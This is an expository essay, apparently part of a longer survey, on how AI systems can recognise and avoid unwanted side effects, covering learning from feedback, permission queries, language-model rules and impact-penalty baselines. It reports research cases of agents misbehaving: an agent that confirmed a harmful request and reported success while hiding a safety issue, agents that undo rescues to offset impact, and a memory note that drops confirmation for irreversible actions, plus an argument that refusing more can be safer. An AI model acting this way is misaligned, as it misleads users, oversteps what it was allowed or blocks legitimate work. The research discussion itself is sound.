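People can also teach an AI directly. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) compared several ways of doing this for an agent that knows its task but nothing about its side effects. In one test, the agent pushes a box across a room as fast as it can, unaware that pushing the box over a rug dirties the rug. In the other, a car splashes pedestrians if it drives through puddles at high speed. Severe side effects carried a penalty of 10 and mild ones a penalty of 5.

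With *approval*, the agent picks actions at random and a person accepts or rejects each one. With *corrections*, the person watches the agent work, stops it when it is about to do something unacceptable, and names a better action. With *demonstrations*, the person does the whole job a few times, and the agent assumes that its plan causes a side effect wherever it differs from the person's. In each case, the agent uses the feedback to train a model that predicts the penalty in situations it hasn't seen, then makes a new plan.

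The agent puts its task first, but it has a limited allowance of performance that it may give up to avoid side effects. It finds the smallest sufficient allowance by comparing its best plan with the best plan that has no side effects. If pushing the box over the rug takes 10 minutes and going round takes 12, it needs an allowance of 2 minutes. If rugs cover the whole floor, no allowance is enough, and someone has to decide how much delay is acceptable for avoiding only some of the side effects.

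Corrections reduced side effects with the fewest samples. Strict approval, in which the person rejected every action with a side effect, also worked well after 500 samples. When the person rejected only actions with severe side effects, the agent didn't learn about the mild ones. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more didn't always solve the problem. The agent saw too few examples of bad actions and learned nothing about places the demonstrator hadn't visited.

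Strict approval became less effective when the agent couldn't avoid all side effects, because a plain "no" to both a slightly dirty rug and a ruined one doesn't help it choose between them. Corrections need the fewest samples, but somebody has to watch all the time, so they use up the time of Yudkowsky's checkers fastest.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested the box-pushing agent with the type of floor left out of its description of the world, so that it couldn't tell pushing a box over a rug from pushing one over bare floor. To the agent, the person then seemed to approve and reject the same action, and the agent learned much less. Similarly, no amount of feedback will teach a robot to protect the widow's bucket in particular if its description of a bucket includes only the volume and salts of the water.

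Deployed robots have had problems of this kind. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. They note that this problem emerged only after the product was in use in Asia. They also point out that a robot can observe an effect without recognising it as a problem. For example, it may detect the scratch it has left on a wall but have no information that anybody minds.

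### Asking before changing something

If the AI doesn't know whether people would mind a change, it can treat the change as forbidden until it has asked. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows how to do this with few questions. The agent sorts the features of its surroundings into free ones, which it may change; locked ones, which it may not; and unknown ones, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise.

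First, it discards pointless questions by working out the best plan for different combinations of answers and dropping any feature that none of these plans would change. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building full of doors and boxes. It never needs to ask about one of the boxes or an outside door, because no sensible route involves them.

Next, the robot chooses what to ask if it may interrupt the user only once, with a question about one feature. Suppose a route that changes nothing takes 20 minutes. Walking over a clean carpet would cut this to 10 minutes, opening a door would cut it to 15, and opening the door and moving a box would cut it to 12. For each possible question, the robot finds the case in which asking a different one would have saved the most time.

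| Question | Time if the user doesn't mind | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carpet | 10 minutes | The user minds the carpet but not the door | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| The door | 15 minutes | The user minds the door but not the carpet | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| The box | 20 minutes | The user wouldn't have minded the carpet | 20 − 10 = 10 |

Asking about the box saves the robot no time, because permission to move the box is useless without permission to open the door. The robot instead asks about the carpet, which limits its largest possible regret to 5 minutes.

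Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets in random places. Their method always found a question with the smallest worst-case regret, and it was much faster than comparing every possible question. Its advantage over a simpler rule of thumb was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

This design is just as safe when the robot asks poor questions, because anything it hasn't asked about remains locked. This partly answers Yudkowsky, since a mistake about what matters makes the robot slower but not more dangerous.

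Sometimes every available plan has a side effect that may or may not be neutral. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, presents a method for this case that asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

All this works only if the robot already has an accurate model of its world and a list of everything it might change. The user also has to foresee the consequences of saying yes. Zhang and colleagues mention that an open door may let the cat escape. If the robot asks whether it may open the door, an owner who isn't thinking about the cat may agree. A better question would mention the cat, but the robot would have to know something about cats and their owners to ask it.

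### Language models and written rules

Language models do learn about cats and their owners. They are trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it about what people like, resent and forgive, so nobody has to supply this information one correction at a time. As Shah pointed out, GPT-3 already contained a lot of this information in 2020. Designers can also ask a language model in plain words whether someone would mind a change, which is close to what Christiano proposed.

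OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for its models, relies on this kind of judgement. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) warned that an assistant might misunderstand a request, for example by deleting the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It told the assistant to identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It also listed controlling side effects as one way to limit the damage from mistakes in carrying out a task.

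According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), a model acting for a user should fill in missing details without asking about each one, while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world. OpenAI revised the rules again on 29 October 2026, with clearer guidance on side effects (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). Under rules like these, the model has to decide for itself which changes matter enough to interrupt the user.

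*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a more systematic way for models to look for objections. A model that is about to change something first predicts what the change will achieve. It then lists specific ways in which the result could differ from this prediction or conflict with the user's task. It gathers evidence about whether any of them is true only after making the list, so it has to commit in advance to what would count against the action. But the method looks for conflicts with the user's task, and a change can fit the task and still upset someone else.

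Knowing that an action is wrong doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it. *SEAM* (2026) compares what models recognise with what they do when they act as agents on websites. In the harmful tasks, a recorded fact about a person was a reason not to confirm a request. The researchers showed a model the pages it would see during the task and asked what they recorded about the person, whether anything should stop the confirmation, and whether to proceed. They also had the model carry out the task, and found that recognising the danger did not reliably lead to safe behaviour.

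When the models did not write out their reasoning first, they failed to mention the relevant fact before confirming in 98.8 per cent of the harmful runs. In one run with written reasoning, the agent noted a potential safety issue, confirmed anyway and reported success without telling the user about the issue. Asking lowered the rate of harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without written reasoning and 11.5 points with it.

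This is a serious problem for the fourth view, because a good predictor of objections is useful only if the agent consults it at the right moment. But it may be easier to fix than ignorance. Designers could have a separate model judge every proposed action and block those it flags, though they would still have to deal with false alarms.

*SEAM* is also limited to harm, and people mind many changes that harm nobody, such as a rearranged desk. How well any model could predict these objections depends partly on how much people agree, and the judges in the study of harm recovery agreed very little about which repairs they preferred. For matters of taste, a model would have to learn about the particular person it works for.

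An AI that learns from one person may also generalise too far from what that person said. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a file the user had added that morning. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user tells it there's no need to check and to just do it. The agent then records for future sessions that the user prefers action over confirmation "even for irreversible actions", although the user had said nothing about irreversible actions in general.

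The researchers then tested a riskier request, to remove an unreliable step that reapplied the access policy for some stored data. Without the note, the agent did not behave unsafely in any of ten runs. In the run they describe, it warned that removing the step might leave the data less restricted and asked the user to confirm, which an agent that followed the note would skip.

Yudkowsky predicted this kind of failure, in which an AI learns a broader rule than its teacher intended and nobody notices until a new situation arises. Unlike the picture-recognition network in his example, the agent wrote its rule in plain English in a file called MEMORY.md, so the user could open the file and correct it.

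## Is a neutral effect easier to recognise than an improvement?

Researchers disagree about whether neutral effects are easier to recognise than good ones, partly because "good" can mean better in one respect or better all things considered. When a patient's tumour shrinks, that is an improvement in one respect. Whether it is an improvement all things considered depends on everything else that happened to the patient and to other people.

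In one sense, neutrality can't be harder to know than improvement, because complete knowledge of what is better all things considered would include knowledge of what is neutral. Naiff and Goel note that an AI with a complete account of human values would have no separate problem with side effects, because the account would cover them too. If every possible change had a score, positive for improvements and negative for harms, the neutral changes would be the ones that scored zero. But someone who had only a list of the neutral changes wouldn't know whether the other changes were good or bad.

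Nobody has such a table, though, and estimated scores can be accurate enough to identify an improvement but too rough to identify a neutral effect. If the estimates could be wrong by 2 points, a change with an estimated score of 10 would still be an improvement, but one with an estimated score of 0 might be a small harm or a small benefit. Designers therefore have to decide how small a harm must be to count as neutral.

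### Why it might be easier

Naiff and Goel give three reasons why an AI might learn about impact more easily than about human values in general. One is that an impact measure has to be accurate only for small changes. Suppose an AI may do anything with an impact of up to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. It will avoid a chemical spill whether the spill's impact is scored as 8 or 10. An AI that pursues improvements has to rank even its most ambitious plans correctly, including plans for a world unlike any that people have judged. But the impact measure still has to give large changes high scores, because a spill scored as 2 would be within the AI's limit.

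Designers can also make the measure err towards caution. If the AI can safely stop, overestimating an impact only makes it less useful, because it avoids something harmless. In 2023, Naiff and Goel gave ChatGPT as an example, since it refused some kinds of conversation that certain users would have valued. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing.

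Another reason is that an impact measure can use rough stand-ins for what people care about, such as whether the moon is still there. A sudden change in the number of smiles would be a reasonable warning that something important had happened, even though that number would be a dangerous goal.

Naiff and Goel's condition for a good stand-in is that it changes a lot only when something people care about also changes a lot. This prevents false alarms but can still miss harms. The moon's position, for example, could meet this condition, but it doesn't change when a robot spills a widow's bath water. To catch every harm, designers also need at least one stand-in to change whenever something people care about changes a lot.

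Finally, people may agree more about what is momentous than about what is good. Naiff and Goel say that Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland had a large impact, though not about whether it was a good thing. Where two people disagree about impact, an AI could use the higher of their ratings:

d(A, B) = max(d(A), d(B)).

Here d(A) and d(B) are the impacts that person A and person B assign to an action. In an invented example, Ana and Ben rate three things an AI could do in their village, scoring impact from 0 to 10 and value from −10 (terrible) to 10 (excellent).

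| Action | Impact: Ana | Impact: Ben | Higher impact | Value: Ana | Value: Ben | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint the village hall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cut down an old oak | 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 | −7 | −3 |
| Dam the river | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | −8 | 0 |

If the limit is 3, the AI may repaint the hall but may not cut down the oak or dam the river. The average value would be a poor guide because it is 0 for both the hall and the dam. Ana and Ben agree that the dam matters a lot, and the AI can act on that agreement without working out who is right about its value.

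The rule also forbids things everybody wants. Ana and Ben might both rate cleaning up the village's drinking water 8 for impact and 8 for value, but the AI would have to leave the water dirty.

The test also becomes stricter as more people take part. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving a harmless action a high rating, the chance that at least one person does so is about 10 per cent with 10 people, 63 per cent with 100 and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. Armstrong and Levinstein have a similar problem when they take the largest change across a set of utility functions, although real people are less likely than arbitrary functions to rate a harmless effect, such as a yellow light, as catastrophic.

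The example of Gandhi and Hitler is also about an invasion, but the measure has to be accurate about small changes, and people may agree much less about those. Ana and Ben disagree most about the oak, the smallest change that either of them minds.

"Low impact" also differs from "neutral". Naiff and Goel treat impact and value as separate, and give the example of an AI that restrains someone it believes might commit a crime. They think the AI should avoid doing this because the impact is high, even though it might be slightly good on balance. An agreed measure of impact would rule out the restraint, but it wouldn't show whether the restraint would make the world better, worse or neither.

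### Holding everything else constant

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalise the hope behind low impact in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. A robot's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, such a robot will eventually reduce people's welfare below any given level, whichever attributes the designers mention. Roughly, the first condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh the gains.

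One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that none of the four can fall below zero.

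| Situation | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Maximise revenue and engagement | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |
| The same, with the others held constant | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 19.48 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Without a restriction, the system uses up all the diversity and well-being to increase revenue and engagement, which leaves people worse off than when they started. If it has to keep diversity and well-being at 6, it can use only the spare resources, and people end up better off.

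Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in one line that, in their model, any gain on the goal is a gain overall if the robot keeps every attribute the goal leaves out at its starting value. Total value then changes only through the attributes in the goal. The proof assumes that the robot can hold the other attributes exactly constant, and that the goal gives the attributes it mentions the value people would give them while the rest stay as they are.

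This result supports the view that neutrality requires less knowledge than improvement. The designers have to know that diversity and well-being matter, but not how much either is worth compared with revenue. They would need to know these relative values to reach the best possible total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how to reach it by repeatedly choosing the attributes people currently care most and least about, then letting the robot trade one for the other while it holds the rest constant. In the table, this means giving up some well-being for revenue until both are at 5.

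But the result doesn't help designers find out which attributes matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes". The robot could still reduce well-being to zero if the designers had never thought of it, but if they told it to hold too many attributes constant, including the position of every air molecule, it couldn't do anything. The proof therefore assumes that somebody has already decided what counts, which is the point that Armstrong's objection about the planets' orbits had reached.

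### Why it might be harder

Armstrong and Levinstein themselves give a reason to think neutral effects are harder to recognise than improvements. They write that designers want an AI to have a low *negative* impact, rather than a low impact overall, but that nobody can define the negative impacts in advance. Designers usually have a much clearer idea of the positive impact they want. A doctor who asks an AI to shrink a tumour can say what would count as success, but could never list everything that should stay the same.

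Checking that one thing has improved is also easier than checking that everything else is unchanged. A scan can show whether the tumour has shrunk. To confirm that the treatment had no other important effects, the doctor would have to examine the patient's liver, memory, mood, savings and family life, among many other things. If an AI had to judge 1,000 such features and was right about each one 99.9 per cent of the time, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of being right about all of them, assuming its mistakes were independent.

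This comparison is a little unfair, because the treatment could shrink the tumour and still leave the patient worse off. To know that it was an improvement overall, the doctor also has to consider its other effects, such as those on the liver. But a large benefit makes this easier. If shrinking the tumour is worth 1,000 points and each of 200 other features can change by at most 1 point, the treatment is worth at least 800 points even if all 200 get worse. The doctor can then be sure that the treatment is an improvement without checking any of those features, but would have to check them to be sure that the side effects are neutral.

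The calculation works because each side effect has a known limit. The side effects of an AI that can affect the whole world have no such limit, and a single one could outweigh any benefit. Designers of a powerful AI would therefore have to consider its side effects whether they aimed for neutrality or improvement. The argument that improvement is easier to recognise is strongest for weak AIs with important jobs.

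### Which consequences of success are acceptable?

Someone who asks an AI for a cure for cancer also wants patients to notice that they are well and to get on with their lives. These are allowed consequences, further results of success that people want or accept. Arbital's article on low impact asks how an AI could distinguish them from side effects it should prevent. The table gives four of the article's examples, along with one possible test.

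| Consequence | Would most ways of doing the task cause it? | Should the AI allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cured patients notice that they are well | Yes | Yes |
| Hospitals lose income after the cure | Yes | Yes |
| Shutting down a nuclear plant releases radioactivity | Possibly | No |
| Pink car paint made of self-copying machines keeps replicating | No | No |

If the AI had to minimise every effect, it would have a reason to hide the cure from the patients. Exempting anything that follows from success at the task would let the patients notice the cure, but it would also exempt the replicating machines, because they follow from the AI's success at painting cars pink.

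Size doesn't distinguish acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones either. The article also describes an AI that does something clever to reduce the chance that a hostile AI will consume whole galaxies. If this succeeded, it could affect far more of the universe than replicating paint that eats some bystanders, but people would want to allow it.

The AI could exempt "okay" consequences, such as the patients' further effects, but not bad ones, such as the paint's. Arbital points out that this distinction depends on values. Low impact was supposed to be simpler than "avoid bad effects", and it loses that advantage if the AI has to find out which effects are bad.

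The hospitals' lost income isn't neutral, because it makes their owners and some of their staff worse off. People call it "okay" because they think curing cancer is worth the loss, and that judgement involves weighing one group's loss against another's gain.

Arbital considers a test that might avoid relying on values by exempting the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Nearly every way of curing cancer leads patients to notice the cure and hospitals to lose income, while very few ways of painting a car involve paint that replicates. The test gives the right answer in these cases but may fail for the nuclear plant. If 60 out of 100 ways of shutting it down release radioactivity, the release is typical and the AI may allow it, even though people would want the AI to look for one of the other 40.

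The answer also depends on how one counts the ways of doing a task. If every possible design for a replicating machine counts as a separate way to paint a car, the dangerous methods might outnumber the ordinary ones. Arbital calls for a rigorous way to count but doesn't offer one.

The article's fallback is a short list of permitted effects. The designers of the cancer-curing AI would specify that people may feel healthier, more people may be alive and they may use more resources. The AI would then minimise all other effects. This reintroduces some values, but far fewer than a complete list of harms would. It also takes advantage of Armstrong and Levinstein's observation, since the list contains the effects designers know best.

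Leaving effects off the list can be dangerous. Cured patients also go back to work, have children and change their wills. If the designers forget to mention work, an AI that minimises all other changes has a reason to keep the patients at home. This mistake overestimates impact, and Naiff and Goel expected such mistakes to only make an AI less useful. That is true if the AI responds to a high penalty by leaving something alone, but it can cause harm if it responds by cancelling out the effect.

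### How much an AI must know, and what its mistakes cost

People in this debate often confuse how much an AI has to know about people to recognise neutral effects with how much damage it does when it gets them wrong. The shorter list of facts in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model concerns the knowledge needed, while Naiff and Goel's point about erring towards caution concerns the damage. Christiano's suggestion that an AI could treat every big change as having a 1 per cent chance of being important also concerns the damage, because the AI can avoid big changes without knowing which ones matter.

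In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an AI with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, such as how many power cuts occur, not actions. They measure, in bits, how much information about the designer's preferences the objective contains. A designer who answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, for example, can supply at most 1,000 bits. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a safe objective for a sufficiently capable AI would need an impractically large number of bits.

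Under the same conditions, an AI that acts at random is safe. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as well as before. Random changes may cause small problems, but it takes considerable skill even to write a change the company would accept. So an AI that isn't trying to achieve anything can be harmless without any information about people's values. The difficulty arises when it has to pursue a goal competently and still avoid harm.

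The proof assumes that the objective doesn't depend on the particular environment the AI is in. An impact penalty that compares the outcome with what would have happened without the AI breaks this assumption. Part of the objective then comes from the environment, so the designer may not have to supply all the information. The proof therefore doesn't show that such a penalty needs an impractical amount of information, though the penalty might still not work.

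A less accurate judge can be the safer one, so the severity of mistakes is a separate question from accuracy. In an invented example, an AI considers 10,000 changes, of which 9,500 are harmless and 500 are harmful. A cautious judge blocks 30 per cent of the harmless changes and allows 1 per cent of the harmful ones. A balanced judge misjudges 5 per cent of each. The penalty for allowing a harmful change is 1,000 points.

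| | Cautious judge | Balanced judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless changes blocked | 2,850 | 475 |
| Harmful changes allowed | 5 | 25 |
| Correct judgements | 71% | 95% |
| Total cost if blocking a harmless change costs 1 point | 7,850 | 25,475 |
| Total cost if blocking a harmless change costs 10 points | 33,500 | 29,750 |

The cautious judge makes many more mistakes but does less than a third as much damage when the penalty for refusing is small. When each refusal carries a 10-point penalty, the balanced judge is slightly better. An office assistant does little harm by refusing to rename a folder, but refusals by an AI that runs an intensive care ward may well do enough harm to make the balanced judge the better choice.

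Mistaken judgements also do more harm when the AI uses them to choose its goals than when it uses them to rule out plans. An AI that looks for the best outcome will tend to choose outcomes whose value it has overestimated. If it only has to check whether a plan is neutral, it may find an ordinary plan that passes and can then stop searching. This advantage shrinks if the AI goes through many plans to find one that passes, because it becomes more likely to find a harmful plan that the check wrongly passes.

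Overall, the arguments for "easier" are more convincing about how much harm mistakes do than about how much an AI needs to know. An AI may need to know almost as much to recognise a neutral effect as to recognise an improvement, and still be safer if it uses that knowledge to decide when to hold back.

### Learning both judgements from the same data

*Decoding moral judgement from text* (2024), a small pilot study, tried to classify what people were reading from their brain signals. Its classifiers distinguished morally charged text from neutral text with 77 or 78 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent, little better than guessing, in distinguishing words that fitted a moral expectation from words that violated one. This suggests that it may be easier to detect whether something matters morally than whether it is good or bad. But the charged text may also have been more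 emotional, and the classifiers may have detected the emotion.

Other results suggest that "neutral" is hard to separate from "good". *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tested whether a model could infer agents' motives from their behaviour. It was right about evil agents 43.0 per cent of the time on average, but about good ones only 30.5 per cent. It mostly mistook good agents for neutral ones, because agents can help others out of kindness, to follow a rule or to maintain a balance. These labels describe motives, so they are only loosely comparable with judgements about effects.

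The same difficulty arises with everyday actions. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a language model that gives short moral judgements. The researchers found the line between good and merely acceptable actions so unclear that they also scored Delphi on the simpler task of separating both from bad actions, which is all a side-effect check needs to do.

Delphi's answers also show how much circumstances determine whether an effect is neutral or bad. It classified mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as okay if you live in the middle of nowhere or if the neighbours can't hear. The effect on the grass is the same each time, so recognising the neutral cases requires some knowledge of neighbours and sleep.

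*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest existing comparison. In it, an expert pursues a known reward but avoids certain places for reasons the reward leaves out. A learner can use the same demonstrations to infer either a *constraint*, which puts those places off limits, or a *reward correction*, which subtracts points for going there. The constraint resembles an instruction to leave something alone, while the correction resembles a judgement of how bad it would be to disturb it.

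Yue and colleagues illustrate the difference with two paths. The path through a forbidden place gives 2 points, the safe path gives 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.5 for the forbidden path explains this choice, because it reduces that path's reward to 0.5. If conditions change so that the forbidden path gives 2.5 points and the safe path gives 0.5, an agent using the same correction takes the forbidden path, which still gives 1 point after the correction. An agent that has learned the constraint still takes the safe path.

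The constraint takes more data to learn. Yue and colleagues calculate how many samples are enough to guarantee a given accuracy, and the number is larger for the constraint by a factor of about 1 ÷ (1 − γ)², or 100 if γ is 0.9. Here γ again sets how much less each later step counts. The earlier paper *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that the simpler approach with reward corrections performed just as well.

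Yue and colleagues then tested both approaches in four gridworlds and in altered versions with a higher reward at the goal and twice the chance of a random move. In the original gridworlds, the agents with reward corrections learned faster. In the altered ones, these agents entered forbidden squares, while the agents with constraints learned to stay out. Learning constraints required more data in these tests but led to safer behaviour when conditions changed.

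The guarantee covers only absolute prohibitions, and only places that are forbidden in both the old and the new environment. The experiment also didn't test whether the learners could identify neutral effects, since neither had to work out whether the expert had gone to a place because it was harmless or because it was useful.

Demonstrations are a poor way to settle whether a neutral effect is easier to recognise than an improvement, because different combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same behaviour, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Someone who always walks round a lawn may be protecting the grass or enjoying the flowers along the path. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) deals with this by treating the expert's reward as the sum of a task-specific part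 and a constraint that applies whatever the task. The method learns both from the same demonstrations, and the researchers tested it in simulations of robots carrying trays, wiping surfaces and following walls. They aimed to reuse the constraint in new situations, not to find out which part was easier to learn.

A more direct experiment would ask people for both judgements. Researchers could show each person 2,000 pairs of scenes, such as a kitchen before and after a robot has worked in it, or a company's files before and after an AI agent has tidied them. For each pair, the person would say how much the difference matters and whether it makes things better or worse. The researchers would then fine-tune two copies of the same language model, one on each kind of answer, using 100, 500 and 2,000 pairs. Starting with a trained model fits Naiff and Goel's suggestion that an AI should learn about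 impact once it has a model of the world.

Both copies would then decide which changes to block in familiar scenes, in unfamiliar ones and in scenes with larger changes than any they had trained on. The researchers would count blocked harmless changes and permitted harmful ones separately, because overall accuracy could hide the difference. They could also let each copy choose what to ask, as in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which selects the most informative kind of feedback when learning a penalty for side effects.

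Naiff and Goel leave open whether an AI could infer impact from human data more easily than reward. One test would be to train two copies of an AI on the same number of human answers, one copy on how much changes matter and the other on what people want. If impact is easier to infer, the first copy should permit fewer harmful changes without blocking many more harmless ones. If both copies missed the same harms, designers would gain little by teaching an AI about impact instead.

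## Neutral compared with what: inaction and unforeseeable effects

Comparing a kitchen before and after a robot has worked in it will reveal some changes the robot didn't cause, such as melted ice cubes or a last sandwich that somebody has eaten. To identify the robot's own effects, one has to compare the kitchen with how it would have been otherwise. The answer depends on the baseline used, and an effect can be neutral by one baseline and harmful by another. Researchers have mostly considered three: the world as it was when the AI started, the world in which the AI never acted, and the world in which it stops acting now.

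### The world as it was at the start

The starting state is the easiest baseline to use, because the AI only has to remember it. Krakovna and colleagues showed what can go wrong with this baseline in a gridworld called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right each time the agent acts, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and getting there takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent knocks the sushi off the belt.

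In this test, agents behaved worse with an impact penalty than without one when the baseline was the starting state. Agents without a penalty usually left the sushi alone, while agents with relative reachability or AUP took it off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can do anything else with it, and with this baseline the penalty includes that loss even though the agent didn't cause it.

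In their later work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference and define it as departing from a default course of action, such as doing nothing, for some purpose other than the current task. To test for it, they remove the task reward. If the agent could still score higher by departing from the default, it has an incentive to interfere.

For example, suppose the sushi is either uneaten or eaten, and the agent can do nothing or keep hold of the dish for ever. Somebody may later give it a task that requires one state or the other. F(uneaten) and F(eaten) are the probabilities of the two tasks, and γ again sets how much less each later step counts. Leaving out the terms that are the same in both cases, the prospect of future tasks is worth

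F(eaten) if the agent does nothing, and
F(uneaten) + γF(eaten) if it keeps the dish.

If γ is 0.9 and the two tasks are equally likely, doing nothing is worth 0.5 and keeping the dish is worth 0.95. The agent would leave the diner alone only if the task that requires eaten sushi were at least ten times as likely as the other.

In the future-task method, the comparison with an inactive agent reduced interference from once per round to zero when the researchers calculated the values exactly, and from 0.64 to 0.05 times per round when a neural network estimated them.

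The starting state becomes a worse baseline the longer an AI runs. An AI that compared a city with its condition ten years earlier would be penalised for every death and every new building since then, including those it did not cause.

### The world in which the AI never acted

The second baseline removes the reason to interfere. The diner also eats the sushi in the world where the agent never acts, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting the diner eat it.

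The world used for comparison is harder to describe than it seems. Experiments usually use a world in which the agent chooses "do nothing" at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that this differs from never deploying the agent, because its mere presence can influence its surroundings. For instance, people may walk around a robot that is standing still.

Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI's start signal never arrives as their baseline, but they acknowledge that people in that world would probably try to turn it on again. The AI would then be compared with the same AI starting a few minutes later, and almost everything it did would seem to make no difference. They suggest designing the AI to ignore these later attempts.

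Under a baseline of inaction, an AI is also not blamed for failing to help. A robot that watches a swimmer drown, for example, has no impact by this standard. In the discussion of a post by Krakovna, one reader said that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from merely not killing them, and asked whether impact measures account for such judgements. Krakovna answered that they don't. If the person would have died even without the agent being deployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

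The best-known problem with the inaction baseline is offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it by giving an agent 50 points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the agent never acts, the vase falls off the end and breaks, so a rescued vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its points and then puts the vase back on the belt.

To see why, suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step on which the vase is off the belt. If it rescues the vase with 17 steps left and keeps it safe, it finishes with 33 points. If it puts it back on the belt after one step, it finishes with 49. The AI that cures cancer and then holds the number of deaths constant does the same thing on a larger scale, because the patients would have died if it had never acted.

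Some agents with this baseline left the vase alone after rescuing it. Their penalty was a version of relative reachability that counted only losses and ignored how many steps it takes to reach a state. A rescued vase can still break later, so the rescue puts no state out of reach and the agent has nothing to offset. But this penalty also gives the agent no reason to avoid reversible disruption, such as moving all the furniture into the garden.

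Undoing an effect can also do more harm than the effect itself. Naiff and Goel worry most about undoing changes made long ago, because people may have based decisions on them. If an AI builds a bridge and takes it down ten years later, the families who moved across the river for work are worse off than if it had never built the bridge.

### The world in which the AI stops now

The third baseline, called stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and takes everything the agent has already done as given. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the vase will stay safe by default, so the agent has no reason to put it back. In the tests, every agent with this baseline kept the vase safe, and nearly all left the sushi for the diner.

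In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is in the air and still intact. By the time it hits the ground, the agent can no longer save it, and it would break even if the agent did nothing. The baseline therefore includes the broken vase, so the agent never incurs a penalty for it.

The usual remedy is the kind of planning that let AUP pass the off-switch test, which researchers call an inaction rollout. Here the agent simulates two futures, one in which it drops the vase and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later time. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step, giving less weight to more distant ones:

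rollout value = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^k × V(state after k idle steps).

Suppose V is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 afterwards, and γ is 0.9. If the agent never drops the vase, the rollout value is 1. If the agent drops it and it breaks two steps later, only the first two terms count, so the value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9), or 0.19. The difference of 0.81 is part of the penalty for dropping it.

Rollouts have their own flaw because they assume the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The agent could plan a safe landing, but the rollout assumes it makes no further movement after leaving the ground, so the penalty for jumping includes a fall that would never happen.

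Doing nothing may also be a terrible default. If an AI is driving along a winding road, it will soon crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an AI judged against this default would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that the never-acted baseline has the same problem if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

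A better default for the car would be to follow the road. But defining such a default for each kind of job is difficult and requires expert knowledge. Turner has suggested training a simpler AI to behave in an ordinary way and using its behaviour as the baseline. An action's effects would then be neutral if they matched those of ordinary conduct, which seems closer to how people judge one another. This baseline would also build the designers' idea of ordinary conduct into the measure.

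### When an AI should undo its own effects

The stepwise baseline removes any reason for an AI to offset, but sometimes people want it to. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door of a house to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door behind it.

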